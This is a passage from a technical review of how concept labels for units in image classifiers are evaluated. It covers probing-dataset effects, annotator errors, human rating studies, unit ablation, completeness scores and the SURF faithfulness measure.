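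They first tried this on 50 output units from each of four ImageNet classifiers. The true class names had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, and randomly chosen names had 0.44 to 0.49. In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet50, average AUCs were 0.96 for labels from INVERT, 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect, and 0.44 for MILAN, which writes free-form descriptions. INVERT has an advantage here because it chooses labels by their AUC. CLIP-Dissect came first on the difference in means. MILAN's low score may partly reflect labels such as "white areas" and "nothing", which are hard for an image generator to draw.

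Telling a true class name from a random one is easier than telling "pet" from "dog". If a unit responds to all pets, generated images of dogs will activate it about as strongly as a mix of generated pet images, so the two labels will get similar CoSy scores. If dogs happen to activate the unit a little more than other pets do, "dog" will score higher. CoSy doesn't penalise a label for leaving out cats, so it favours labels that are too narrow.

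Switching to IoU would not solve this. CoSy treats every control photograph as lacking the concept, although some of them show pets, and IoU would count those photographs against the right label. AUC and the difference in means are less sensitive to these errors. That makes them reasonable choices for generated images, but it also prevents them from detecting a name that is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues propose having another model mark the concept in all the images, including the controls.

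CoSy is still used as a benchmark, including by *LINE* (2026), a labelling method that generates pictures of candidate concepts to choose its labels. Such a method may have an advantage on CoSy, which also uses generated pictures.

### Two probing datasets, two names

Even a good metric can only compare a unit with the images and labels in the probing dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same ResNet18 scene classifier with two datasets from the Broden collection, ADE20K (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

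Network Dissection found a label above its threshold for 123 units with both ADE20K and Pascal. The two labels were very different for 60 of these units according to the main text, or 69 according to the appendix. Unit 239, for example, was labeled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. Some units might respond to both concepts, but only 7 of the 69 had an IoU above 0.04 for both.

Concept activation vectors (CAVs) also changed with the dataset. For each of 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one CAV on each of the two datasets. The CAVs detected their concepts well, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88, but the mean cosine similarity between the two directions for a concept was only about 0.08, little more than one would expect from unrelated directions. This probably exaggerates the disagreement, because many units' activations rise and fall together, so two CAVs can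 weight them differently and still produce similar outputs.

A third method fitted a weighted sum of labelled concepts to the classifier's predictions. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when the concepts came from ADE20K, but plaything and road when they came from Pascal.

Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20K images, and Pascal's bedroom images often show little more than a person or an animal asleep on a bed. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how well each dataset represents the classifier's usual inputs by retraining the classifier's last layer to reproduce its original predictions on that dataset. The retrained layer agreed with the original on 75.7% of ADE20K images and 63.7% of Pascal images. They recommend a probing dataset that resembles the training data, but few datasets with concept labels exist. La Rosa and Gilpin's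 later method makes that advice easier to follow because it needs no hand-drawn outlines.

Yan and colleagues try to measure the uncertainty in a unit's label. They draw 100 new datasets from the original by sampling its images with replacement, label the unit with each, and report the most frequent labels that together account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. On a ResNet-50, Network Dissection's labels were more stable than CLIP-Dissect's, which included abstract words such as "fostering". The method guarantees a minimum chance of including the right label, but only if that label is among the candidates and truly scores higher than every other by some margin. Resampling ADE20K produces only ADE20K images, so it would not reveal that labeling with Pascal gives "horse".

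*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) found that the most frequent explanations usually stayed the same across two separate samples of images showing the same behaviour. This is evidence that the explanations were not due to chance in which images were sampled, but it has a similar limit, because a bias shared by the whole collection could produce the same agreement.

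*Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) gives each concept's importance an error range. The range is wide if the concept is missing from the probing dataset or can't be predicted from the network's activations. For a dataset without horses, the method should therefore report that the importance of "horse" is unknown, which is more useful than reporting with high confidence that it is zero.

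### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network detects beds and uses them to recognise bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt this when beds are harder to detect than bedrooms. They trained linear probes for the Broden concepts on a ResNet18's activations and compared the probes' performance with the scene classifier's. The median average precision, adjusted as if every concept and class were equally common, was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For birds, the medians were 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

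The gap also appeared within individual explanations. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, but the five concepts that best explained it all scored lower, from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". Each of ten randomly chosen scenes had at least one concept among its top five that scored lower than the scene itself.

The comparison is uneven because a whole network had learned the scenes from a large training set, while each concept had only a linear probe and sometimes little more than ten positive examples. A network might also combine unreliable signs of a toilet, a shower and a bathtub into a reliable decision about a bathroom. If a concept is hard to learn, that is therefore a reason to doubt an explanation that uses it, but it does not refute the explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

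One response is to take the concepts from the network itself. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) does this and finds, as expected, that its concepts are easier to predict. However, a model supplied the labels, and the paper notes that high scores show only that the concepts are consistent and learnable, not that they mean what their names suggest. Piratla and colleagues instead keep the whole list but give less weight to concepts that the layer's activations can't predict. They proved, for a simple case with one relevant concept, that as irrelevant concepts are added, an ordinary linear fit becomes exponentially less likely to rank the relevant one first, while their method still ranks it first.

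### How many concepts can people use?

Ramaswamy and colleagues also ran a study with 125 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Those who received concept-based explanations marked which concepts they saw in a photograph, and the explanation used their answers to score each of four scenes. They then guessed which scene the classifier had chosen. Another group saw example images for each scene instead.

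| Explanation | Time per image | Concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

The figures for predicting the model's answer assume that people choose the scene that scores highest on the concepts they marked. With more concepts, people took longer and missed more of them, but these predictions hardly changed. Concepts also offered little advantage over example images, which took less time.

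Participants then chose among explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after seeing how often each matched the classifier. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%), while 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that people can handle at most about 32 concepts. The study did not test recognition beyond 32, so this limit depends largely on what people said they preferred. Someone debugging a classifier might accept a longer list if the explanation were more accurate.

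The limit applies only to the concepts people see, so a method can consider more. In *ConSim* (2025), some methods produced 500 concepts, but the explanations included only those above a threshold of importance. The readers in that study were language models, so it doesn't show how many concepts a person could follow. Shortening a list can leave out part of what the classifier does. When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number of concepts, explanations from MCD and HU-MCD became more faithful until the gains levelled off, while those from CRAFT and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one measure. The point where faithfulness stops improving is a natural place to cut the list.

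### When the human labels are wrong

All these scores treat the human labels as correct. This is unsafe for ImageNet's validation images, which researchers often use for probing. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites an error rate of 5.83% from one review, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) gives an estimate of about 20%. Errors are also unevenly distributed across classes. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes a check of 13,450 images, mostly of wild animals, with help from ecologists. About 12% of the labels were wrong overall, and more than 90% were wrong in some classes.

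When a concept is rare, a few annotation errors can greatly lower the score of a correct label. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 100 striped images in a dataset of 10,000. If annotators miss 20 of them and wrongly mark 99 (1%) of the other 9,900 as striped, the unit's IoU is 80/(100 + 99), or about 0.40. With correct annotations, it would be 1.

Wrong labels can also raise a score. Large classifiers tend to reproduce systematic errors in their training labels, so if people regularly mislabel one species as another, a unit may match the mistaken label better than the actual species.

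The damage from label errors is easier to measure in concept bottleneck models, which learn from concept labels directly. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) added errors to the training labels. For birds, a 10% error rate cut accuracy by 16.6%, and a 30% rate cut it by 51%. For a different set of animals, a 30% rate cut accuracy by only 9.4%. Almost all of the loss came from wrong concept labels rather than wrong class labels. These results concern training, so they don't show how much the same errors would change a unit's score.

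In many disagreements, both labels are valid. Around 20% of ImageNet validation images have more than one valid label, often because they show several objects. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators accepted another label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of images. Annotators also selected far fewer labels when they compared several and chose the main object than when they judged each label separately. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) gives the example of the label "passenger car", which seems less suitable once "school bus" is also an option.

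Words like "dirty" have no exact boundary, so more careful checking can't settle every case. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that probes can identify only concepts that people have defined precisely enough to label. NeuronEval can keep some of the ambiguity, because an entry in the concept list may be the share of people who see the concept. If three out of five people call a kitchen dirty, correlation can use 0.6 for that image, whereas IoU requires rounding it to 1.

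## Do people agree that the labels fit?

The most direct way to check a unit's name is to show people the images that activate the unit and ask whether the name describes them. This doesn't require a labelled dataset, but the answers depend on which images people see, and people disagree with each other.

### The 2017 crowd test

In 2017, Bau and colleagues tested whether people agreed with Network Dissection's labels for units in an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. For each unit, online raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and answered yes or no to whether a phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases were Network Dissection's labels, and others were descriptions that people had written for the same units in an earlier study.

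| Layer | Units counted | Human-written phrases accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The percentages cover only units whose human-written phrase one group of raters had already accepted. A second group then judged the same phrases, which is why the human figures are below 100%. At conv5, 71% of 194 units is about 138, or just over half the layer. This selection also favours the human phrases, because it leaves out any unit with a poor human phrase and a good automatic label.

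Network Dissection did worst in the first layer, where units respond to colours and simple textures. Broden has labels for only 11 colours and 47 textures, compared with 584 objects and 234 parts for the later layers. People writing their own descriptions had no such restriction. Bau and colleagues add that people seem to recognise and agree on objects more easily than on textures and shapes. That probably explains less of the gap than the limited label set does, since acceptance of the human phrases rose by only 9 percentage points between conv1 and conv5, while that of the automatic labels rose by 34.

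### Five people name the same maps

People accept someone else's label more easily than they think of the same one themselves. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) asked five people to invent names for heatmaps of 12 bird species. Each heatmap showed which part of a photograph had activated a feature that counted towards the species.

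The features came from a surrogate, a small network that Hamidi-Haines and colleagues had attached to one of the classifier's layers and trained to reproduce each species' score from five features. The study is therefore weak evidence about the classifier's own units, but it still shows how much people agree when they name the same pictures.

Annotators saw all 73 to 170 important maps for a species together, without knowing which feature had produced which map. They sorted the maps into groups, named the groups and left out any maps they couldn't interpret. For most species, they left out roughly 20% to 40% of the maps. They mostly agreed on which ones to leave out, since usually either all five people named a map or none did. Some of the unnamed maps highlighted the edge of the photograph or an unclear bit of background. Others made sense but had too few similar maps to form a group.

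The researchers compared two annotators by matching their groups so that the matched groups shared as many maps as possible. When each group could match only one other, 78% of the maps that both annotators had named fell into matching groups. This rose to 91% when one group could match several. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how finely to divide the maps. For example, one annotator's "wing" matched another's "open wing" and "body".

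People agreed less on the names than on the groups. With one-to-one matching, 57% of the matched maps had equivalent names, such as "beak" and "nose". The figure was 98% if one name only had to include the other, as "wing and eye" includes "wing". Multiplying the 78% of maps placed in matching groups by 57% suggests that two people put a map in matching groups and gave it equivalent names about 44% of the time.

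If automatic labels matched a person's wording as often as another person's labels do, they would therefore look wrong more than half the time. A yes-or-no test is more forgiving, because someone who wrote "wing" might also accept "open wing". The 91% from the crowd test is therefore compatible with the 44% here, and neither is the only correct limit on how well labels can score.

Even a single annotator often gave different names to maps of the same feature. The name an annotator used most often for each feature covered about half of the maps that annotator had named.

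### Choosing which images to rate

Ratings of a unit's strongest examples measure only recall. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses human ratings to estimate the correlation between a unit's activations and the presence of the named concept over a whole dataset.

Cost makes it difficult to check the labels with human raters. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw a concept's name and 15 images and selected the images that showed the concept. Each task cost six cents, or 0.4 cents per image. At that rate, three ratings for each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would cost $600 per name.

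A small random sample would take less work, but it might contain no examples of a rare concept, so the researchers chose the images likely to affect the result most. Correlation is the average of ā × c̄ over all images, where ā is the activation and c̄ is the presence of the concept, each after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

1. Use SigLIP, which scores how well a text fits an image, to estimate c̄ for every image.
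2. Make the chance of selecting an image proportional to the size of ā × c̄.
3. Mix these chances with an equal chance for every image, in the ratio 80 to 20.
4. Ask people whether the selected images show the concept.
5. When averaging, give less weight to images that had a higher chance of selection.

Suppose that 1% of images show the concept and that SigLIP identifies them correctly. Among images whose activations are equally far from average, step 2 is then 99 times as likely to select one that shows the concept as one that doesn't. The sample will usually include images that show the concept but barely activate the unit, which count against a name that is too broad. Step 5 corrects for the uneven selection, and step 3 limits each image to at most five times its ordinary weight.

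This sampling reached the same accuracy with about 13 times fewer images, but the benefit depends on how well SigLIP detects the concept. With 180 images per unit, the average error in the correlation fell from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP detected almost perfectly. For concepts that it detected little better than chance, the error barely changed (27.1% against 26.8%).

### Combining unreliable ratings

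In a trial with known ImageNet labels, the raters were wrong about 23% of the time. When a concept is rare, this error rate can produce more wrong selections than correct ones. If 100 images out of 10,000 show the concept and each image gets one rating, raters with this error rate will select 77 of the 100 but also 2,277 images that don't show it.

*Beyond Top Activations* therefore converts the ratings for each image into a probability, using Bayes' rule:

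P(concept | ratings) = P(ratings | concept) × P(concept) ÷ P(ratings)

P(concept) is the probability before anyone rates the image. If it is 5%, three "yes" ratings raise it to 66%, but two "yes" ratings and one "no" raise it to only 15%. A majority vote would treat both cases as a definite "yes". The starting probability can be the same for every image or come from SigLIP. If SigLIP gives 50%, two "yes" ratings and one "no" raise it to 77%.

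Combining ratings this way reduced the number needed to about a third. Together with the sampling, it cut the estimated cost of rating 1,000 names from about $90,000 to $2,160. Each name received three ratings on each of 180 images.

Using SigLIP instead of human raters gave an error only about 15% higher, so it is a reasonable choice for someone with little money. But the trial used ImageNet classes, most of which SigLIP recognises well, so the result may not hold for a medical classifier.

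### Which labelling methods did best

The main study covered 100 units from a late layer of a ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer (ViT), both trained on ImageNet. It compared the five methods that scored best of seven in a preliminary test using SigLIP. These were CLIP-Dissect, INVERT, Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations (limited here to one concept per unit), and DnD and MAIA, which use language models to write descriptions. Network Dissection was not among the top five, probably because Broden lacks the animal species that many late ImageNet units respond to.

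The table shows the average correlations. "With SigLIP" means SigLIP supplied the starting probabilities, and "ratings only" means every image started at 5%.

| Method | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | ResNet-50, ratings only | ViT, with SigLIP | ViT, ratings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanations | 0.180 | 0.126 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.157 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
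| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.056 |
| DnD | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.069 |

Linear explanations came first in every column. The researchers think this is because no other method was designed to fit the whole range of activations. The language-model methods concentrate on the strongest examples, so their descriptions are often too specific. The descriptions also vary more in quality. For example, MAIA produced "Undetermined Selectivity", which doesn't name anything a rater could look for in a photograph.

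The first two columns for each network differ partly because linear explanations also use SigLIP to choose their names. SigLIP's mistake about a concept could therefore raise the score of a name it helped to choose. When only the ratings were used, linear explanations were still significantly better than INVERT, MAIA and DnD, but their lead over CLIP-Dissect could have been due to chance (p = 0.06 for the ResNet-50 and 0.43 for the ViT). Oikarinen and Weng developed the two leading methods, linear explanations and CLIP-Dissect, and also worked on DnD.

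An earlier version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), used half as many images and two raters instead of three. Linear explanations and CLIP-Dissect came first and second on average there too. But MAIA was slightly ahead of INVERT, so the order of the lower three is uncertain.

All the scores are low. A correlation of 0.245 means the name accounts for about 6% of the variation in a unit's activations. Some units have no good single name. For example, one in the ResNet-50 responded to both trains and invertebrates. But several ViT units had correlations above 0.5, including one that seemed to respond only to ibex and mountain goats.

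Errors by the raters also lower the scores. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between raters, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.27 for the ResNet-50 names and 0.19 for the ViT names. In the earlier trial, it was 0.40 among online raters and 0.77 among three of the researchers, who rated a sample of images for the same ten units. Much of the disagreement in that trial therefore seems to come from the raters rather than the concepts. A task of 15 images took about 15 seconds, which left little time to look carefully.

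### Rating formulas about scenes and birds

Correlation requires people to judge one image at a time. La Rosa and Gilpin asked for broader judgements of their open-vocabulary formulas. They recruited 100 people with experience of AI rating tasks and excluded three who finished suspiciously quickly. Participants saw images in which only the areas that strongly activated a unit were visible, and rated how many of the concepts in a formula met a condition, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Each participant answered ten questions on each of three conditions:

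- Alignment: the concept appears in at least some of the visible areas.
- Precision: the concept is as general or specific as what the areas show.
- Relevance: the concept would help to distinguish the classes.

The study compared formulas based on human outlines, on a segmentation network with a fixed list of concepts, and on the open-vocabulary network.

| Classifier and source of outlines | Alignment | Precision | Relevance |
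|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, human | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes, fixed list | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Scenes, open vocabulary | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds, human | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds, fixed list | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds, open vocabulary | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

The open-vocabulary formulas did about as well as those based on human outlines for scenes, and scored far higher on relevance for birds. The outline-based formulas' low score on birds is unsurprising, because the outlines came from ADE20K, whose objects mostly have nothing to do with bird species. The open-vocabulary list included bird species, colours and parts, so its names were likely to sound relevant whichever unit they described.

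The fixed-list method scored highest on alignment for birds because its formulas always included "bird". Every photograph showed a bird, so participants could hardly reject the word. They also rated it highly for precision, even when the visible areas showed only heads or wings. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that people were reluctant to give the lowest score to a name that was only slightly too general. Many of these formulas contained just one concept, which left little room for a middle score.

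Each average in the table also covers only about seven units, because the study divided 60 units per classifier among three methods and three conditions. Each method explained different units, so some of the differences between methods may reflect which units they received. La Rosa and Gilpin themselves recommend evaluating such formulas mainly with numerical scores, and using user studies for qualities that are hard to calculate, such as relevance.

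### Recognising a concept without a supplied name

Grobrügge and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the concepts found by HU-MCD, which come without names. Participants saw an image with one region highlighted and five groups of example regions, each for a different concept from the same class. They were asked which group the highlighted region belonged to and could choose up to three groups or none. They also said which groups were recognisable and described those in one or two words. The image-matching experiments by Colin and colleagues did not ask for descriptions.

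Forty-one people completed the study, which compared HU-MCD with ACE and the original MCD. Grobrügge and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 20%, which they gave as the accuracy of random choice. They measured how similar the descriptions were using word vectors, which place words with related meanings close together.

| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct group chosen | 70% | 43% | 31% |
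| Concepts recognisable | 67% | 46% | 50% |
| Recognisable and described differently from the others | 61% | 38% | 38% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

People found half of MCD's concepts recognisable but chose the right group less than a third of the time. Grobrügge and colleagues attribute this to many of the concepts within a class looking alike. People's descriptions support this explanation, since two descriptions of the same MCD concept were hardly more similar (0.41) than descriptions of different ones (0.38). A check that presents one concept at a time would not reveal that the concepts look alike.

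HU-MCD did better on every measure, but some of its advantage probably comes from how it divides images. It uses the Segment Anything Model, which learned from outlines made by people, so its regions tend to be whole objects or parts. MCD shows coarse blocks that may cut across an object. The study therefore shows that HU-MCD's examples are easier to understand, but not that the classifier divides images into the same regions.

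### Specialist names and irrelevant ones

The participants in these studies mostly judged everyday things. *Beyond Top Activations* warns that online raters may favour simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge. For example, most people could confirm that a photograph of a retina shows yellow spots, but they couldn't say whether "drusen" is the right name. Combining ratings by majority vote or Bayes' rule doesn't solve this, because it helps with occasional mistakes but can't make up for knowledge that all the raters lack.

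Experts could judge such names, but they are harder to recruit. La Rosa and Gilpin decided against limiting their study to people who understood both logical formulas and the classifier's task, because they would have found too few. Recruiting doctors to check a medical classifier's names would be more practical if they only had to mark whether each image shows the concept, as in *Beyond Top Activations*, instead of interpreting a formula.

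Knowing the subject well is not enough to know what the classifier does with a concept. An ornithologist can say whether eye colour distinguishes two species, but the classifier might separate them by something else. The relevance scores in La Rosa and Gilpin's study have the same limitation, because participants judged whether a concept would be useful for the task, not whether the classifier used it.

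Conversely, a concept that seems irrelevant can affect the classifier's answer. Among the concepts HU-MCD found for "tailed frog" were human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs in photographs. Anyone can see that the highlighted regions show hands, but not whether the classifier would still recognise the frog without them.

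## Do the named concepts account for the classifier's decisions?

Whether the classifier relies on the human hands in photographs of tailed frogs depends on what its later layers do with that information, so naming the hands correctly doesn't settle the question. Researchers test this by removing a concept to see whether the classifier's answer changes, or by keeping only the concepts to see how much of the answer remains.

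### Correct names for unused information

A unit can track snow perfectly and still have no effect on the decision. Suppose a network has only three classes, "ski resort", "glacier" and "kitchen", and its last step adds twice the unit's activation to each class's score. Snow raises all three scores equally, so the class probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between scores. TCAV would still give snow the maximum score for "ski resort", because it uses the derivative of one class score at a time.

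Networks carry information they don't use. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), some of it may be left over from earlier processing. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested language networks with an artificial property that varied at random and so could not help with the task. Probes still detected the property well above chance. Networks with smaller representations performed the task about equally well even though probes detected the property less accurately, so the extra information had not been helping them.

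Linear probes can detect features that the network doesn't use. One detected a microscope artefact that Rane and colleagues' network could not have relied on, and the snow unit in the example doesn't even need a probe. A review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), describes a common view that is too optimistic about linear probes. It holds that they reveal features the network uses, while more complex probes may infer features it doesn't use.

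### Switching units off

In the ski resort experiment, Bau and colleagues directly tested the effect of removing units. Using training photographs, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much accuracy on ski resorts fell when they set that unit alone to zero. They then removed groups of units and measured accuracy on photographs held back from training. They did not retrain the network, so it could not adjust to the missing units.

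| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy in the first column of results and 0.27% in the second. Without the 20 units most important for ski resorts, the network could hardly recognise them, but it did almost as well as before on scenes overall. With only those 20 units, it still recognised ski resorts but little else. The other classes followed the same pattern. Removing a class's 20 most important units reduced average accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points.

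Overall accuracy can hide what a unit does. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing one unit usually changes overall accuracy little but significantly lowers accuracy on some classes.

Bau and colleagues also changed the input instead of the units. They altered a photograph of a ski resort too slightly for people to notice, but the network then classified it as a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and units for beds, heads and sofas became more active. Over more than 1,000 altered images, the units that changed most were those most important to the original class and the new one. This supports the removal results, because the network processed these images normally, with no units removed.

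These experiments show that the units affect the classifier's decisions, but they are weaker evidence that the names are accurate. The name "snow" describes the unit's top 1% of activations, whereas setting the unit to zero removes all of them. Oikarinen and Weng found that a unit's strongest activations can account for very little of its effect, so the ski resort classifier may depend on the "snow" unit partly for its weaker responses to something else. Bau and colleagues also found that units important to only one class, or to none, matched human concepts less well than units important to many, so the units that set one class apart may be the hardest to name.

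### Deleting concepts from images and activations

A concept that has no unit of its own is harder to remove. Kumar and Ahuja compared how researchers have done it:

- ACE covers the concept's pixels with grey.
- MCD fills in the pixels to match their surroundings.
- HU-MCD masks them so that the network largely ignores that region.
- CDISCO, a method from Graziani's group, covers pixels with grey in one test and sets the weights associated with a concept to zero in another.
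- CRAFT sets the concept's coefficient to zero, rebuilds the activations and measures the change in the class score.

In each case, researchers remove the most important concepts first. If the network's performance falls quickly, they take this as evidence that the explanation found the right concepts.

Kumar and Ahuja reject these tests for two reasons. First, nobody knows how to remove a concept completely without affecting others. For example, a grey patch that hides a wheel also adds a grey shape. Second, an activation of zero may not mean that the concept is absent. If a unit's activation is about 3 on photographs without snow and 5 on photographs with it, setting it to zero removes more than the snow's contribution.

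The other reason is that removal can produce activations that no photograph would produce, and the network's response to these may say little about how it normally works. Suppose two units always have equal activations in real photographs, and a later unit computes

ReLU(a₂ − a₁ − 1)

and adds the result to the score for "bedroom". In real photographs this is always zero. If both activations are 3 and a researcher sets a₁ to zero, the later unit's activation jumps to 2 and the network may answer "bedroom". The researcher would conclude that the first unit represents evidence for "ski resort", but the change came from a step that has no effect on any real photograph.

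*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found such departures from natural activations across a wide range of interventions. They can be harmless or harmful, depending on how the later layers respond. Kumar and Ahuja also cite an attack in which researchers changed a model's behavior on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on features it should not use. Averaging over realistic values of the removed concept would be safer, but it requires a lot of computation.

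Rejecting every removal test seems too strict. Zeroing 20 units in Bau and colleagues' network barely reduced its accuracy on the other scenes, so the removal had not simply broken the network. The objections are more serious when researchers use a removal test to decide which of two explanation methods is better, because each method's developers chose their own way of removing concepts. For example, HU-MCD beat MCD on its own developers' removal test, but on Kumar and Ahuja's measure it won only when both methods used few concepts.

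Removal can also miss a concept that the network uses. If two units both represent snow and the next layer needs only one of them, removing either one alone has no effect.

### Recovering the answer from the concepts

In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) ran the opposite test, keeping the concepts and discarding everything else in the activations.

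1. Measure how strongly each concept's direction is present in each part of the input, and set weak values to zero.
2. Train a small network with 500 hidden units to turn these concept scores back into a full set of activations.
3. Pass the rebuilt activations through the rest of the original classifier, and count how often its answer matches the true label.
4. Calculate the completeness:

   completeness = (accuracy from concepts − guessing) ÷ (original accuracy − guessing)

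For example, one of their classifiers recognised 50 kinds of animal with 90% accuracy, compared with 2% for random guessing. If its concepts alone allowed 46% accuracy, the concepts' completeness would be (46 − 2)/(90 − 2), or 0.5.

Completeness is a property of a set of concepts, and leaving out just one concept can reduce it from 1 to 0. Yeh and colleagues imagine a classifier whose answer depends on whether an odd or even number of concepts is present, where each concept appears independently in half the inputs. Someone who knows which concepts are present can work out the answer, but can only guess if they don't know about one of them.

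ConceptSHAP divides the credit among concepts using the Shapley value from game theory. A concept's importance is the average increase in completeness when it joins the set, taken over every order in which the concepts could join. Suppose "snow" alone has a completeness of 0.5, "mountain" alone has 0.3, and together they have 0.9. Snow adds 0.5 if it joins first and 0.6 if it joins second, so its importance is 0.55. Mountain adds 0.3 or 0.4, so its importance is 0.35. The importances always sum to the completeness of the whole set, which is 0.9 here. In the odd-or-even case with two concepts, each adds 0 when it joins first and 1 when it joins second, so each has an importance of 0.5 even though neither is useful alone.

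Yeh and colleagues also searched for concepts by maximising completeness, and added a term favouring directions with similar examples. They tested this on pictures containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels. People shown example patches identified all five with this method and an average of three with ACE.

For a network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. Two consisted mostly of negative phrases and two mostly of positive ones. To test each concept's effect, the researchers added five of its typical phrases to the end of each review. The average prediction, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), changed from 0.516 to 0.103 and 0.364 with the negative concepts, and to 0.594 and 0.678 with the positive ones. Adding phrases avoids some of the problems of editing activations because the input is still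 text, but a review that ends in unrelated fragments is also unnatural.

The completeness score has a weakness as a measure of what the classifier does, because it counts correct labels rather than agreement with the classifier. A set of concepts could lead to 90% accuracy by getting different images right. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, instead measure how closely the best possible function of the concepts could reproduce the classifier's own outputs. They prove that

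error of the best function ≤ error after rebuilding the activations ≤ L × reconstruction error

where L is the most that the rest of the network can magnify a change in the activations. Good reconstruction therefore guarantees good completeness, provided L is not too large. Just before the last layer of a ResNet-50, the error after rebuilding was only about a quarter of this limit, mainly because the reconstruction errors lay in directions that had little effect on the class scores. That is not always so, as Bhusal and colleagues' test of CRAFT showed.

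A set of concepts can be perfectly complete even if no one can name any of them. The layer's own units, for example, are complete because together they contain all the information that later layers receive. Kůr and colleagues therefore state that the meaning of the concepts needs a separate evaluation. In their framework, when every later step is a weighted sum, the concepts' contributions sum exactly to the output computed from the rebuilt activations, which can differ from the classifier's original output.

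### SURF: a weighted sum with nothing to learn

Kumar and Ahuja object that completeness tests let extra machinery do the work. A trained network of 500 hidden units may recover the answer from the concepts, but a person reading the explanation has no such network. They propose Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), which uses only what the explanation contains, namely how much of each concept is in the image and how important each concept is to each class:

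estimated class score = importance₁ × amount₁ + importance₂ × amount₂ + …

Each class has one such sum, plus the classifier's constant for that class. SURF doesn't fit any weights. The formula has the same form as the classifier's last layer, with the length of each class's weight vector serving as the importance.

SURF compares the estimated outputs with the real ones in two ways, each averaged over the test images:

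score error = average over classes of |real score − estimated score|

probability error = ½ × sum over classes of |real probability − estimated probability|

The probability error is the share of probability that would have to move from one class to another to make the two lists equal. It runs from 0 to 1 and is easy to compare between networks, but it mostly reflects the classes with high probability in either list. The score error weights every class equally, but its size depends on the network. It can also be large when the probabilities are identical, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change them.

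Both errors cover every class, which matters because an explanation can lead to the right answer and still misrepresent the alternatives. Suppose a scene classifier has three classes:

| Class | Classifier | Estimate from the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ski resort | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| glacier | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| kitchen | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The explanation's top class matches the classifier's, so it would score perfectly on a measure that counts matching answers. But its probability error is ½ × (0 + 0.40 + 0.40) = 0.40. The classifier nearly answered "glacier", but someone using the explanation would think it nearly answered "kitchen" and would look for the wrong kind of mistake.

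### Random concepts as a check on the measures

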